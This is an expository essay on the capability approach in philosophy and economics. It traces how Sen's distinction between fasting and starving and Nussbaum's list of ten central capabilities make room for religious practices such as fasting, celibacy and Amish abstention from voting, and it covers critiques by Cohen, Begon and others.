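# Capabilities or functionings: how the capability approach makes room for cultural and religious difference

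## Capabilities, functionings and the problem of cultural difference

The capability approach is a framework in philosophy and economics for judging how well people live and how justly a society treats them. Those who use it ask what each person is able to do and be, while other economists ask about people's income or satisfaction. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?". The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later used it to build a theory of what justice requires at a minimum, and the United Nations Development Programme uses it in its annual Human Development Reports.

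Anyone who compares lives across cultures will find people who choose to go without things that most others consider part of a decent life. A monk gives up sex and marriage, a believer fasts on holy days, and an Amish farmer, whose Christian community keeps apart from much of modern society, does not vote. A standard that required everyone to eat regularly, have a sexual partner and take part in politics would class all three as deprived, which seems false and insulting. But an observer with no standard at all would have no basis for judging that a labourer is deprived when he starves because he cannot afford food, or that a woman is deprived when she does not vote because men have threatened to beat her.

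Philosophers have argued over this for decades without settling it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes the dispute as one between universalists and communitarians. Universalists want moral norms that hold across borders. Communitarians such as Michael Walzer argue that no single standard of a flourishing life can be substantial enough to be useful and still leave room for reasonable differences. Universalists accuse communitarians of relativism, and communitarians reply that universal theories either contain too little to guide anyone or rest on unstated premises that only some cultures share. Nussbaum believes the capability approach gets past this impasse.

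Resourcism is the view that everyone should get a fair share of money and legal rights and be left to do the rest, since money is useful to people with very different ideas of a good life. Sen's objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* sets out, is that people differ greatly in what they can do with the same resources. A bicycle gives no transport to a person without legs, even if she likes having it. Two people with the same idea of a good life and the same goods may therefore be unequally able to live it. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, cites Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi's work on a Chilean household survey, in which income alone did not significantly explain shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. So Sen looked for a measure that goes beyond resources without prescribing how people end up living.

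### The basic terms

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as cycling to work, as opposed to owning a bicycle. Functionings need not be strenuous. Nussbaum (2011) points out in *Creating Capabilities* that they include good health and lying peacefully in the grass.

A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote, and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. She lacks the capability to vote. Someone who lives next door to the polling station and stays at home has the capability but not the functioning. Neither person votes, so turnout figures don't distinguish between them. Similarly, a person who fasts and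 a person who starves may be equally underfed, although only the one who fasts could eat.

A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to her, of which she lives one. Combinations matter because options that are open separately may not be open together. A poor single parent in a country with few social services can take a job with long hours and a long commute, which pays for her family's food, or she can stay at home and look after her children properly. A survey that checked each option separately would count both as open to her, though she has to give one up. Religious minorities can face the same problem. Nussbaum describes a labour market that leaves Christians free on their holy day but in which Jews and Seventh-day Adventists lose their jobs for refusing to work on Saturdays. Their capability sets do not include both keeping their jobs and observing their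 holy day.

Nussbaum further divides capabilities according to where the obstacle lies. An internal capability is an ability a person has developed through training and upbringing, rather than an inborn talent. Examples include literacy, political skill and the confidence to speak in public. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the outside conditions that let the person use it, or, as she put it in Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), "internal formation with external possibility". Many governments educate people well enough to criticise the government, then punish them for doing so. Many believers know how to practise their religion but live under a state that does not protect the practice. In both cases people have the internal capability but not the combined one. A state can also offer outside opportunities while neglecting internal capabilities. Nussbaum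 credits the Indian state of Gujarat with high political participation but faults it for neglecting education, information and confidence among women, the poor and religious minorities.

She admits that the distinction is not sharp, because people usually acquire an ability by exercising it and may lose it through disuse. She also admits that it is difficult to apply in practice. She infers that people in Gujarat are able to vote from the fact that they do vote, and she sees no easy way around that inference, although a person might be "fully capable of voting and yet choose not to vote". Functionings are nearly always easier to observe than capabilities, but a researcher who relies on them will tend to miscount people who have a capability and choose not to use it, the group for whom the distinction was drawn.

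### The threshold and the list of ten

Nussbaum wants governments to secure combined capability for each person up to a threshold, the minimum level that justice requires. She describes this minimum as ample, and people who need more help to reach it should get more. A surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another, so a comfortable and well-fed citizen still has a claim against the state if it violates her religious freedom. Each nation sets the exact level, within limits, in keeping with its history. For some capabilities, the threshold must be equality. Decent housing may be enough even if others have better, but a state that gave minority religions some freedom but less than the majority has would insult their members, which is why Nussbaum objects to the Saturday rule.

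The threshold applies to ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Four of the things that religious people most often decline fall under these headings. Bodily health includes adequate nourishment. Bodily integrity includes safety from assault, "opportunities for sexual satisfaction" and choice about having children. Control over one's environment includes political participation. Play means being able to laugh and enjoy recreation, and Nussbaum defends its place on the list by pointing to women who come home from a paid job to housework and care and have no leisure. The list is worded throughout in terms of "being able to", so a celibate person or a strict ascetic does not fall below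 the threshold merely by leaving an opportunity unused.

The list also protects religion directly. It includes freedom of religious exercise under "senses, imagination and thought", liberty of conscience under "practical reason", and a ban on religious discrimination under "affiliation". Practical reason is most likely to trouble a traditional believer, because Nussbaum defines it as the ability to form an idea of the good and to reflect critically on the plan of one's life. She gives it and affiliation a special role in organising the other eight capabilities. She argues that a government that feeds people well but gives them no say over their own health and nutrition is caring for them as if they were infants.

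### Where Sen and Nussbaum part

Sen uses capability mainly to compare how well people are doing, between countries or groups or over time. Such comparisons can be made without a complete list of capabilities or a threshold below which a shortfall counts as unjust, and Sen supplies neither. He often treats health, education and political liberty as especially important, but he rejects what he calls a "pre-determined canonical list" drawn up by theorists without public discussion. He thinks the people concerned should decide which capabilities count, and for how much, through public reasoning and democratic procedures.

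He does not expect them to agree on everything, and for many purposes they need not. Suppose four groups value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. They must choose between a policy that provides one unit of literacy and two of health and a policy that provides two of literacy and one of health. If *w* is the weight on literacy, the first policy is worth *w* + 2 and the second is worth 2*w* + 1, so the first is better by 1 − *w*. This difference is positive for all four groups because none of them gives literacy a weight above 1/2, so they can choose the first policy without agreeing on the weights.

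Nussbaum instead wants the capability approach to specify the minimum that every government owes every citizen, in a form that can serve as a basis for constitutional law. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) argues that a general commitment to freedom is too vague for this purpose. The freedom of the rich to finance election campaigns reduces the worth of other people's votes. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty is an injustice in itself. In a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen answered that freedom as such is always good, although people can misuse it, as they can misuse physical strength. Nussbaum found this unconvincing, because some freedoms are by definition freedoms to commit an injustice and so have no innocent use.

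Nussbaum has the better argument on this point, at least where justice is at issue. A court cannot enforce "freedom", and a religious minority needs to know that its freedom of worship will not depend on the next round of public reasoning. She adds that many traditional ideas of justice have made women second-class citizens, which is a reason to ask who does the reasoning when a community settles its own list. Her case is weaker against Sen's comparative work, where she grants that he can reasonably do without a systematic list. *Making Capability Lists* (Claassen 2011) presents the dispute as a choice between a democratic solution and a philosophical one. The contrast is less stark than that, because Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision, states its items abstractly and leaves their detailed meaning to each nation's legislature and courts.

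### Two complaints

Critics of both authors draw on four terms from political philosophy. Paternalism is interfering with a person's liberty for their own good, as when the police fine a motorcyclist for riding without a helmet. Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote a particular account of what makes a life good. A government acts on this view when it subsidises opera because it thinks opera lovers live better. Neutrality requires the state not to favour some citizens' ideas of the good life over others'. Political liberalism, which the American philosopher John Rawls developed, holds that basic principles should be acceptable to citizens with different religious and secular beliefs. Nussbaum considers herself a political liberal. She offers her list for political purposes only and does not base it on claims about God or the soul, so that believers and unbelievers can each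 accept it for their own reasons.

People who accuse the capability approach of "imposition" may be making either of two complaints. The first is that people are made to live in a certain way. The Amish farmer would have this complaint if a law fined him for not voting, and it concerns paternalism if the law's purpose is his own good. The second is that the choice of options favours some ways of life, even if nobody has to take them up. This complaint concerns perfectionism and neutrality. A government can give grounds for one complaint without the other. The opera subsidy favours opera without forcing anyone to attend, and the helmet law compels the rider to wear a helmet without favouring a life of prayer over a life of trade, or the reverse.

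If governments aim at capabilities and leave functionings to the individual, they largely remove the complaint about paternalism. The state makes food, the vote and leisure available, and the monk and the farmer can decline them. The complaint about perfectionism is harder to meet, because someone still had to decide that political participation and play belong among the ten capabilities and that pilgrimage, say, does not. Discussions of the approach often treat the two complaints as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual case for capabilities, which is that they open up a range of lives and so privilege no particular account of a good one. But even a wide range of lives can favour some accounts over others. The same entry notes that Barclay (2003) disputed whether Nussbaum's theory is a form of political liberalism.

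This complaint also applies to Sen, even though he declines to write a list. He defines the relevant capabilities as freedoms to do and be what people "have reason to value", and he relies on reflection and public scrutiny to determine what that is. Jansson (2015), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, objects that Sen assumes deliberation is valuable before any deliberation has reached that conclusion. A community that takes its values from scripture or its elders may reasonably doubt that this procedure is neutral towards its way of life, even if nobody asks its members to change how they live.

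## Sen on fasting and starving, 1980–1993

Sen had the idea of capability several years before he had the example of fasting. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture published in 1980, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should want people to have equal amounts of, and built his answer on the case of a disabled man. The man gets half as much happiness from any given income as someone who is very easily pleased. Utilitarians would give more of the money to the easily pleased person, because they want the largest possible sum of happiness. Rawls's theory, which favours whoever has the smallest share of goods such as income, rights and opportunities, would give the man nothing extra for his disability, because his share is no smaller than anyone else's. A rule that helps whoever is least happy overall would favour him, but only while he was unhappy.

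Sen then supposes that the man is cheerful. He may be religious and expect a reward after death, or accept his disability as a just penalty for something he did in a past life. He now has no claim under any of these rules, yet he still can't move about, and Sen thinks he still has a need that others should meet. He lacks a "basic capability", the ability to do certain basic things. Sen's examples include moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs and taking part in the social life of the community. Sen adds that how much weight each deserves depends on the society.

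Sen first uses religion to explain why contented people may still be deprived. By 1985 he was also using it to explain why low achievement may not be a sign of deprivation, since a person who eats very little may be keeping a fast. Anyone who measures deprivation across cultures has to allow for both possibilities, but the 1979 lecture covers only the first. In it Sen looks at what people are able to do, but he does not yet discuss people who choose not to do what they can.

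### From goods to a capability set

Sen turned the idea into a formal model in *Commodities and Capabilities*, a short book published in 1985. The model starts from goods and ends with all the lives a person could lead.

Let *x* be a bundle of goods, such as bread and cooking oil, and let *c*(*x*) be the list of its characteristics, the properties that make the goods useful. Bread provides calories and protein whoever owns it. Economists began to analyse consumption this way in the 1950s and 1960s, but Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, finds an earlier version in the work of the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange. Lagrange measured vegetable foods in units of wheat, according to how much nourishment they gave, and all drinks in units of wine.

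What these characteristics do for someone depends on the person and on how she uses them. If she uses them in way *f*, she achieves the functionings *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)), where *b* lists how well nourished she is, whether she can entertain friends, and so on. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom buys and eats more food than the other but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Pregnancy, a cold climate, heavy work and customs that call for food at ceremonies and festivals also raise the amount of food a person needs. Sen takes from Adam Smith the functioning of appearing in public without shame, which requires different clothes and shoes in different societies. Culture therefore matters in the model even when people want the same functioning, because they may need different goods to achieve it.

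A person can usually get more than one bundle of goods and use each in more than one way. Let *X* be all the bundles within her reach and *F* all the ways of using them that are open to her. Her capability set *Q* contains everything that some choice from *X* and *F* would produce:

*Q* = { *f*(*c*(*x*)) : *x* in *X*, *f* in *F* }

The life she actually leads is one member of *Q*.

Three undernourished people illustrate the parts. A labourer with no money has too little food in *X*. A man with severe parasites may have plenty of food in *X* but no way in *F* to get nourishment from it. A fasting believer has food in *X* and could nourish himself with it, but does not eat it. All three may have the same low level of nourishment in *b*, but only the believer has good nourishment in *Q*.

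In "Well-being, Agency and Freedom", lectures he published the same year, Sen distinguished a person's well-being from their success as an agent, meaning how far they achieve their goals, whatever those are. Someone who gives up a great deal for a cause may succeed as an agent while their well-being falls. Many religious fasts seem to fit this pattern. A believer who fasts out of duty need not think hunger is good for them, so an observer can accept that the believer is worse nourished without concluding that anything has gone wrong.

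### One level of nourishment, two people

Sen compares fasting with starving in *The Standard of Living*, which he delivered as lectures in Cambridge in March 1985 and published as a book in 1987. He grants that it is largely right to judge a living standard by functionings, since they are what a life consists of. But suppose a person can choose among four ways of living, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. If B, C and D then disappear, the person can still live as he wanted to, yet Sen thinks it reasonable to say that he has lost something. Sen then describes two equally undernourished people, a very poor woman who has no alternative and a very religious man who has chosen to go without food.

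Suppose nourishment is scored from 1 (badly undernourished) to 3 (well nourished), and both people are at 1. The man could be at 1, 2 or 3, so his capability set is {1, 2, 3}. The woman could only be at 1, so hers is {1}.

| Way of scoring | Man who fasts | Woman who starves | Different scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved functioning | 1 | 1 | No |
| Capability set, valued by the chosen option | 1 | 1 | No |
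| Capability set, valued by the best available option | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Refined functioning | 1, chosen from {1, 2, 3} | 1, from {1} | Yes |

Scoring by achieved functioning ignores a person's options. Scoring by the chosen option is supposed to measure the capability set, but it gives the set the value of whichever member the person picks, so it produces the same score. If a famine then empties the shops, the man's set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {1}, which puts him in the same position as the starving woman. His score stays at 1 because he was already not eating, so this method doesn't register the loss of all his food.

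Scoring by the best available option separates the man from the woman, but it does not register the loss of his option to fast. Suppose he is in prison and a doctor force-feeds him until he is well nourished. His set is now {3}, but his best option was already 3, so again his score does not change. The option to decline food never raises this score because it is never the most nourishing one. An official who used the score could replace every free choice of diet with compulsory good meals and report no change.

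It is also unclear whose values decide which option is "best". Sen distinguishes judging a person's living standard by values widely shared in the society from judging it by the person's own. On a holy day the man may sincerely believe that fasting is the best thing to do. If the researcher uses the man's own ranking, his best option is the one he has chosen, and the famine again counts as no loss to him. If the researcher ranks by nourishment, the man gets credit for a meal he thinks it would be wrong to eat. Sen argues that any complaint of paternalism should be about overriding people's own evaluation of their lives, not merely about departing from their happiness or desires. That complaint would have some force against a researcher who told the man that his fast had brought him down from 3 to 1.

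### Refined functionings

Sen's solution is to describe a functioning together with the options it was chosen from. A functioning described this way is a refined functioning. Going without food when food is available is therefore a different refined functioning from going without food when there is none. In a passage of *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen defined fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options".

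This description includes both of the losses that the single scores missed. The famine changes "1, chosen from {1, 2, 3}" into "1, from {1}", so the man who was fasting is now starving. Force-feeding changes it into "3, from {3}", which differs from the situation of a neighbour who eats well because he wants to. Sen argues that choosing is itself one of the things people do. If a life consists of doings and beings, then leaving out the choosing makes even a description of how the person lives incomplete. This claim is stronger than saying that options are useful in case one changes one's mind. Nussbaum later used the example to persuade religious citizens that they could support capabilities as a political goal.

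But a refined functioning is a description, not a score. Ranking one above another requires judging how much the options matter. Some cases are easy under a rule Sen calls dominance, which ranks one life above another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. The man who fasts is as nourished as the starving woman and has better options, so he ranks above her, provided that options count as valuable at all. Dominance does not rank him against the prisoner whom the doctor feeds by force, who is better nourished but less free. Sen is content to leave some comparisons open.

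Counting a person's options would often be misleading. Someone who can reach nourishment levels of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 has three options, like the man who fasts, but still can't get a proper meal. If she stays at 1, it would be odd to say that she is fasting. Sen says in a note to the lectures that the extent of a person's freedom depends on how good the alternatives are as well as how many there are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a tenth brand of washing powder, which adds much less to a person's freedom than the right to vote in a democratic election. So before a researcher can describe someone as fasting, she has to decide which alternatives are good enough to make the refusal a real one. She can't get that judgment from Sen's notation. She also needs surveys to find out what options an actual person has, since the example only stipulates them.

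The idea is also somewhat circular, since a capability set consists of functionings, but a refined functioning already includes a capability set. Sen acknowledges this, and notes that once functionings are described richly enough, one can ask again which refined functionings are open to the person. He doubts that these formal problems matter very much. He wants readers to accept that some kinds of freedom belong among the conditions of a person's life. The example works for that purpose, because anyone who agrees that the man and the woman are in different situations, although they are equally thin, has accepted this.

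### Whether capability still needs its own measure

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings*, concludes that concern for freedom and concern for full information both favour refined functionings over a pure capability approach. He treats a refined functioning as a pair made up of a functioning and a capability set. People who prefer capabilities to functionings often say that a capability set gives information about freedom and also contains at least as much information as the functionings do, but Fleurbaey disputes the second claim.

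The numbers above support his point. The man who fasts and the neighbour who eats well have the same capability set, {1, 2, 3}. A researcher who records only capability sets can't tell them apart, although one is badly undernourished and the other is not. With the pairs, she can distinguish the two men from each other and both of them from the starving woman. Each pair already includes a capability set, so she doesn't need a further capability measure. This saves her no work, because she still has to find out what each person could have done.

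Fleurbaey also gives reasons why achievements, and not only opportunities, may matter when we evaluate a society. Apart from anything in his argument, there is a practical reason to look at achievements, which is that a record of opportunities may be wrong. Imagine a district where official figures say that everyone can reach 3 and where half the people are at 1. An official who looks only at opportunities has nothing to investigate. One who also looks at achievements will want to know whether it is a season of fasting or whether the food in the figures never reached the villages. He can ask that question without making anybody eat. Knowing how people live and deciding what the state should bring about are separate tasks, and the case for respecting a fast depends mainly on the second. (What kind of value the unused options have is a question that the philosopher Ian Carter later pressed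 against defenders of capability.)

### Cohen's infants

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1993), in *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, criticised both Rawls and Sen on what people should have equal amounts of. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, sets out Cohen's objection to Sen in detail before replying to it.

Cohen agreed with Sen that people differ in what they can get out of the same goods, that happiness is too narrow a measure of what goods do for people, and that something important lies between the goods and the happiness. But he thought "capability" was the wrong name for it, because a capability is something a person can use, and goods also benefit people who do nothing. A baby gets nourishment and health from food without exercising any freedom to become nourished. Adults can get nourishment from a drip, or stay healthy because there is no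 malaria where they live. Cohen called everything that goods do for people "midfare", which includes capabilities, the functionings people achieve by using them, and the benefits that reach people without any action of their own. He accused Sen of leaving out these last benefits and so of having an "athletic" picture of well-being, in which nothing is good for us unless we achieve it ourselves.

Sen replied in "Capability and Well-being", which appeared in the same 1993 volume. He wrote that he had never intended any athleticism and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He considered active choice an important part of living freely, but not the only part. He also returned to his example of the rich person who fasts and the poor person who starves, and complained that midfare does not distinguish them. Begon thinks this complaint is uncharitable, and she is right,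 because Cohen includes capability within midfare and the two people differ in capability. The complaint would succeed only if midfare counted nothing but benefits received.

In his main reply, Sen can include the benefits of living without malaria only by saying that a person becomes freer when something she values happens, even if she had no part in it. Cohen found this an implausibly weak idea of freedom. It also fits poorly with the fasting example, which depends on the man's having a choice. Suppose that a religious prisoner wants to fast and that his jailers, who don't know this, happen to bring no food that day. He goes without food, as he wished, but it would be strange to say that he was free to eat or to fast.

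Begon agrees with Cohen that freedom requires control and that people can benefit from things they did not choose. But she denies that this refutes the capability approach, because she takes capabilities to be what a just government should aim to provide, not a full account of what is good for people. She thinks a government should give people control over the central parts of their lives because they can decide for themselves, even if they sometimes end up worse off as a result.

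Begon sets demanding conditions for this control. People must choose without coercion and with adequate information. Their choice must take effect whatever they choose, so somebody with the capability for nourishment can choose either to fast or to eat well. The well-nourished prisoner in the earlier example therefore lacks this capability. The choice must also not depend on anyone's favour. Begon borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a benevolent ruler who pays for his country's clinics and schools but could stop whenever he liked. His subjects may be healthy and educated, but in her view they lack the capabilities for health and education. Sen is less strict. He counts a disabled woman as able to leave her home if volunteers always choose to help her, just as he would if she had servants who must obey her. Begon's standard seems better for religious minorities, who have often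 been tolerated only as long as a particular ruler wished.

Malaria is a harder case for Begon because people cannot choose individually whether to live with it. If the government drains the swamps, it drains them for everyone. She answers that governments may try to eliminate malaria because people surrounded by it have no secure opportunity to be healthy. The absence of malaria is a means to that capability, not a capability itself. She thinks the people affected should decide together, with equal votes. Those who lose the vote do not get what they wanted, but nobody has treated them as incapable of judging. A majority could require a harmless vaccine against a serious disease, but normally not one that made half of its recipients infertile, because that would take away their control over having children. She leaves open whether Jehovah's Witnesses should have to accept even the harmless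 vaccine.

The fasting example depends on the fact that one person can refuse food while his neighbour eats, so a government can make food available to everyone and still respect the fast. But a person who objects to clean air, drained swamps or immunity across a whole population usually can't opt out alone. For benefits of this kind, aiming at capabilities does not by itself leave room for dissenters, and a vote protects a small religious group less than a right to refuse would.

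Begon's reply succeeds for adults who can choose. Cohen showed that capability is not the whole of well-being, but a defender of capabilities can accept this and still hold that the state should offer the fasting man food and let him decide. The objection still stands for infants. Begon mentions babies when she presents Cohen's view, but she builds her answer around environmental benefits such as freedom from malaria, and respect for a person's choices gives no guidance about someone who can't yet make any. People owe food to a baby even if they know that she will die before she is old enough to choose anything, so the duty can't rest only on the options that food gives her later. They owe her nourishment itself, which is a functioning, and most writers on the subject accept this for infants and for people whom severe disability or dementia has left unable to choose. Because a baby cannot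 fast, the distinction between fasting and starving does not apply to her, and she is starving if her parents withhold food for religious reasons.

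## Nussbaum's argument that believers can accept capabilities, 1990–2003

Sen compared a man who fasts with a woman who starves to show what economists should record when they measure how well people live. Nussbaum used the comparison to ask what a government may promote on behalf of all its citizens when they disagree about God, sex and the purpose of life. This is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether the people who live under a state's principles can accept them. An economist can describe a fast correctly even if the man fasting disagrees with the description, but a government that uses taxes and laws to pursue a goal needs one that he could support without giving up his faith.

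### From good functioning to shared principles

Nussbaum (1990), in *Aristotelian Social Democracy*, argued that political institutions should develop citizens' capabilities and ensure that everyone has access to the circumstances needed for good human functioning. She contrasted this goal with those of liberals who want the state to increase wealth or welfare, or to equalise resources. Believers have some reason to be wary of her goal, because the state may start from a theory of good human functioning that they reject. Nussbaum (1997), in *Capabilities and Human Rights*, admitted that earlier versions of her list of capabilities had seemed to give the traditional political liberties too small a place, and presented a new version to correct the emphasis.

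In the same article she raised the believer's worry herself. Some deeply religious people prefer strenuous fasting to being well nourished, while other people prefer celibacy or work so intensely that they have no time for play. She asked whether her list implied that these lives were not fully human, and that governments should nudge people towards food, sex and recreation. She answered that it did not, because the political goal is capability. She still thought that functionings matter, and that a life with no functioning would be nothing to applaud, however many opportunities it contained. But she argued that a government should provide the opportunities and let citizens decide what to do with them.

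Her main reason for leaving this decision to citizens changed over the next few years. In 1997 she already hoped that people from many traditions could agree on the list, but she defended capability as the goal by appealing to the importance of practical reason, which she thought made other functions human and not merely animal. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, traces this idea to Nussbaum's reading of Karl Marx. A starving person grabs at food to survive, without the thought and company that belong to a human meal. On this view, the state lets people choose because choosing is part of what makes a human life good. A nun who considers her vow of obedience the best thing she ever did may not accept that reason.

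By 2003 Nussbaum had a better answer for the nun, which she gave in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. She sided with Rawls against John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz, two liberals who hold that autonomy is essential to a valuable life and that society may promote it generally. Mill disparaged Calvinists for their obedience. Nussbaum supposes that a state run on his principles would leave Calvinists' civil liberties alone but design its schools and other institutions to disfavour them. She thinks this shows too little respect for people who prefer to live under religious authority. In her view, the state should respect that preference as long as the state firmly guarantees basic opportunities and ways of leaving. In this argument, the state aims at capability because citizens can share that goal even if they disagree about the value of choice.

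### The argument in steps

Nussbaum's argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Citizens hold different views of what makes a life good, and some of these views give no special value to autonomy.
2. Many citizens would feel violated if the state required a functioning that their view rejects.
3. The same citizens can endorse the matching capability as an entitlement of everyone.
4. Basic political principles should be ones that citizens with different views can endorse for their own reasons.
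5. So the state should aim at capabilities, which people of different faiths can share as a goal, and not at functionings.

The fourth step is political liberalism. Without it, the other premises would only describe what people will put up with. Nussbaum borrows Rawls's term "overlapping consensus" for agreement among people who differ on much else. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, a reply to Noah Feldman, she compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose framers, she says, also meant their list to be one that people from different parts of the world could affirm despite their other differences.

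In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum considers why it should matter whether believers can endorse her list of capabilities, if the list is right anyway. She responds to the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who had argued that desires matter to an account of the quality of life only because satisfying them brings pleasure and because they help us find things that are good on other grounds. Nussbaum adds respect as a further reason. She thinks that politics "comes from people and what matters to them, not from heavenly norms". But she doesn't treat desires as decisive, because people often adjust what they want to unjust treatment.

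For similar reasons, a feeling of violation can't be decisive on its own. A shopkeeper may feel violated by a law against hanging a "No Blacks here" sign, but Nussbaum considers the freedom to hang it unjust in itself. So the second step has to concern people whose refusal doesn't affect other people's entitlements, such as an Amish farmer who stays home on election day and deprives nobody else of a vote.

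The argument also does not show that capabilities are a better goal than resources. It counts against functionings as a goal, but a monk who would feel wronged by an order to eat could accept a fair share of income for everyone as easily as a capability for nourishment. In 1997 Nussbaum described her approach as very close to Rawls's resource-based one, and compared her list to a set of opportunities that it is rational to want whatever else one wants. To defend capabilities over resources, she still needs Sen's point that a bicycle is no use to a person without legs. The argument from pluralism shows that she can use this point without losing the room for different ways of life that made resources attractive.

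### Voting, worship, sex and play

Her best-known example is voting. According to Nussbaum, the American Amish believe that it is wrong to take part in political life but endorse the right of citizens to vote. Compulsory voting would force them to do what their religion forbids. If the state guarantees everyone the right to vote but does not require anyone to use it, they can support the arrangement without voting. She cites no survey or Amish source for this, so the example shows that someone can consistently hold both beliefs, but not how many Amish people do.

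A government might instead make voting compulsory and exempt religious objectors. The Amish would then not have to vote, but they would have to convince an official that their objection was sincere. The exemption also wouldn't cover a citizen who had lost interest in politics or disliked all the candidates. If the state aims at the capability to vote, nobody has to explain why they didn't vote.

Nussbaum argues that atheists and members of minority faiths can support the free exercise of religion even though they would object to a state church that forced everyone to worship. But the distinction between capabilities and functionings gives no reason to object to a state church that nobody has to attend, because such a church requires no religious functioning. Anyone who objects to it would have to argue that it gives citizens of other faiths a lower standing, which is a complaint about equal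 respect.

As with fasting, Nussbaum does not object to celibacy when a person has normal opportunities for sexual satisfaction and renounces them. She does oppose female genital mutilation, the cutting of a girl's or woman's genitals for non-medical reasons, because it takes away a woman's opportunity to choose a sexual life and, she adds, her opportunity to choose celibacy. A woman whose sexual capacity other people have destroyed may live as a nun does, but unlike the nun, she has not given up something that was open to her.

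In Nussbaum's terms, the cutting damages an internal capability. A woman whose family keeps her in the house, or a widow whom custom forbids to remarry, still has the internal capability for sexual pleasure but lacks the outside conditions for using it. A change in law or custom may free the secluded woman, but it can't undo the cutting. Nussbaum's remark about celibacy applies most clearly where cutting has destroyed the capacity for a sexual life. If a woman can still have a sexual life, she can still choose celibacy, so the objection to cutting has to rest on the injury itself and on other people having decided for her.

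Believers who fast or remain celibate also have a reason of their own to want the alternative available. Nussbaum argues that its availability gives these choices their moral value. An ascetic who accepts this needs food to be available, since otherwise he would be making no sacrifice by fasting. This reason doesn't apply to the Amish, who don't regard voting as a good they are giving up and could avoid politics equally well in a country without elections. For them Nussbaum needs a weaker claim, which she also makes, that people are hardly harmed by having an option they don't use.

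Nussbaum's last case is the person who chooses overwork over play. She contrasts this person with women whose housework leaves them no leisure and with workers whose hours the law does not adequately limit. The contrast is sound, but the effect on workers depends on how the state protects leisure. If a law lets employees refuse to work beyond a certain hour, the enthusiast can stay and his colleague can go home. But this law may fail to protect the colleague if the employer promotes only those who stay. A law that forbids anyone to work beyond that hour protects the colleague by taking away the enthusiast's choice. Overworking, unlike fasting, can therefore reduce other people's options.

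### Six ways of respecting difference

In her 2003 paper Nussbaum names six ways in which she has built respect for cultural difference into her list:

1. She treats the list as open to revision.
2. She words its items abstractly and lets each nation specify them. A rule on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States.
3. She bases the list on no religious or metaphysical doctrine.
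4. She makes capability the political target, and not functioning.
5. She includes the freedoms of speech, association and conscience among the central items.
6. She separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She recommends it to every nation, but would allow military or economic sanctions only in certain very grave cases involving crimes against humanity.

Only the choice of capability as the target leaves each person free to decline an item once a nation has decided what the item means and begun to provide it. Suppose a democratic country makes voting compulsory. The Amish could campaign for a change because the list is open to revision, but people who think politics is wrong are badly placed to run a campaign. The list's abstract wording might even help the majority, whose legislature could specify political participation as a duty. The government could defend the law without mentioning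 religion, by arguing that high turnout makes parliament more representative. Nussbaum's restraint about sanctions protects the country from foreign governments, but it does not protect an Amish farmer whose own government fines him for not voting.

Freedom of conscience would help him more, since he could claim that the law violated it. But it covers only refusals based on conscience. Someone who works through every weekend, or who is celibate because he prefers to live alone, may have no principle to appeal to. If governments aim at capability, these people don't need one. Aiming at capability also protects refusals of items that have no obvious connection with religion, such as play and nourishment.

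Kao warns that a list open to endless cultural revision may slide into the relativism that Nussbaum set out to oppose. Making capability the target avoids this risk, because a woman can decline to vote without removing the vote from the list for everyone else. Individuals can therefore live differently without weakening what the state owes each of them. Nussbaum does make exceptions in some areas, where she would let governments require functionings even of adults.

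### Communities that want an option removed

The argument protects an individual who declines an option, but doesn't by itself protect a community that wants the option to be absent. Suppose the elders of a religious village want nobody there to vote, because they fear that party politics will divide the congregation. They are already free to stay at home, but none of Nussbaum's premises gives them a claim to deny their neighbours the choice. On her view, every villager has a claim to a polling station that she can reach and to protection from anyone who threatens her on the way.

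Nussbaum intends this result. Kao reports that in the 2000 book she puts each person before the interests of larger groups such as religions and families, and demands that these institutions reform when their practices harm the central capabilities. In a note to the 2003 paper, Nussbaum is "very skeptical" of proposals to add group cultural rights to the list, because she thinks every group contains a hierarchy. If a state gave the village a right to its culture, the elders would probably decide what the culture required. She also argues that nations which refuse to protect health or education in the name of pluralism often deny people, especially women, the chance to work out what culture they want. In her view, the most meaningful pluralism requires that each person have a life of her own and some choice about it.

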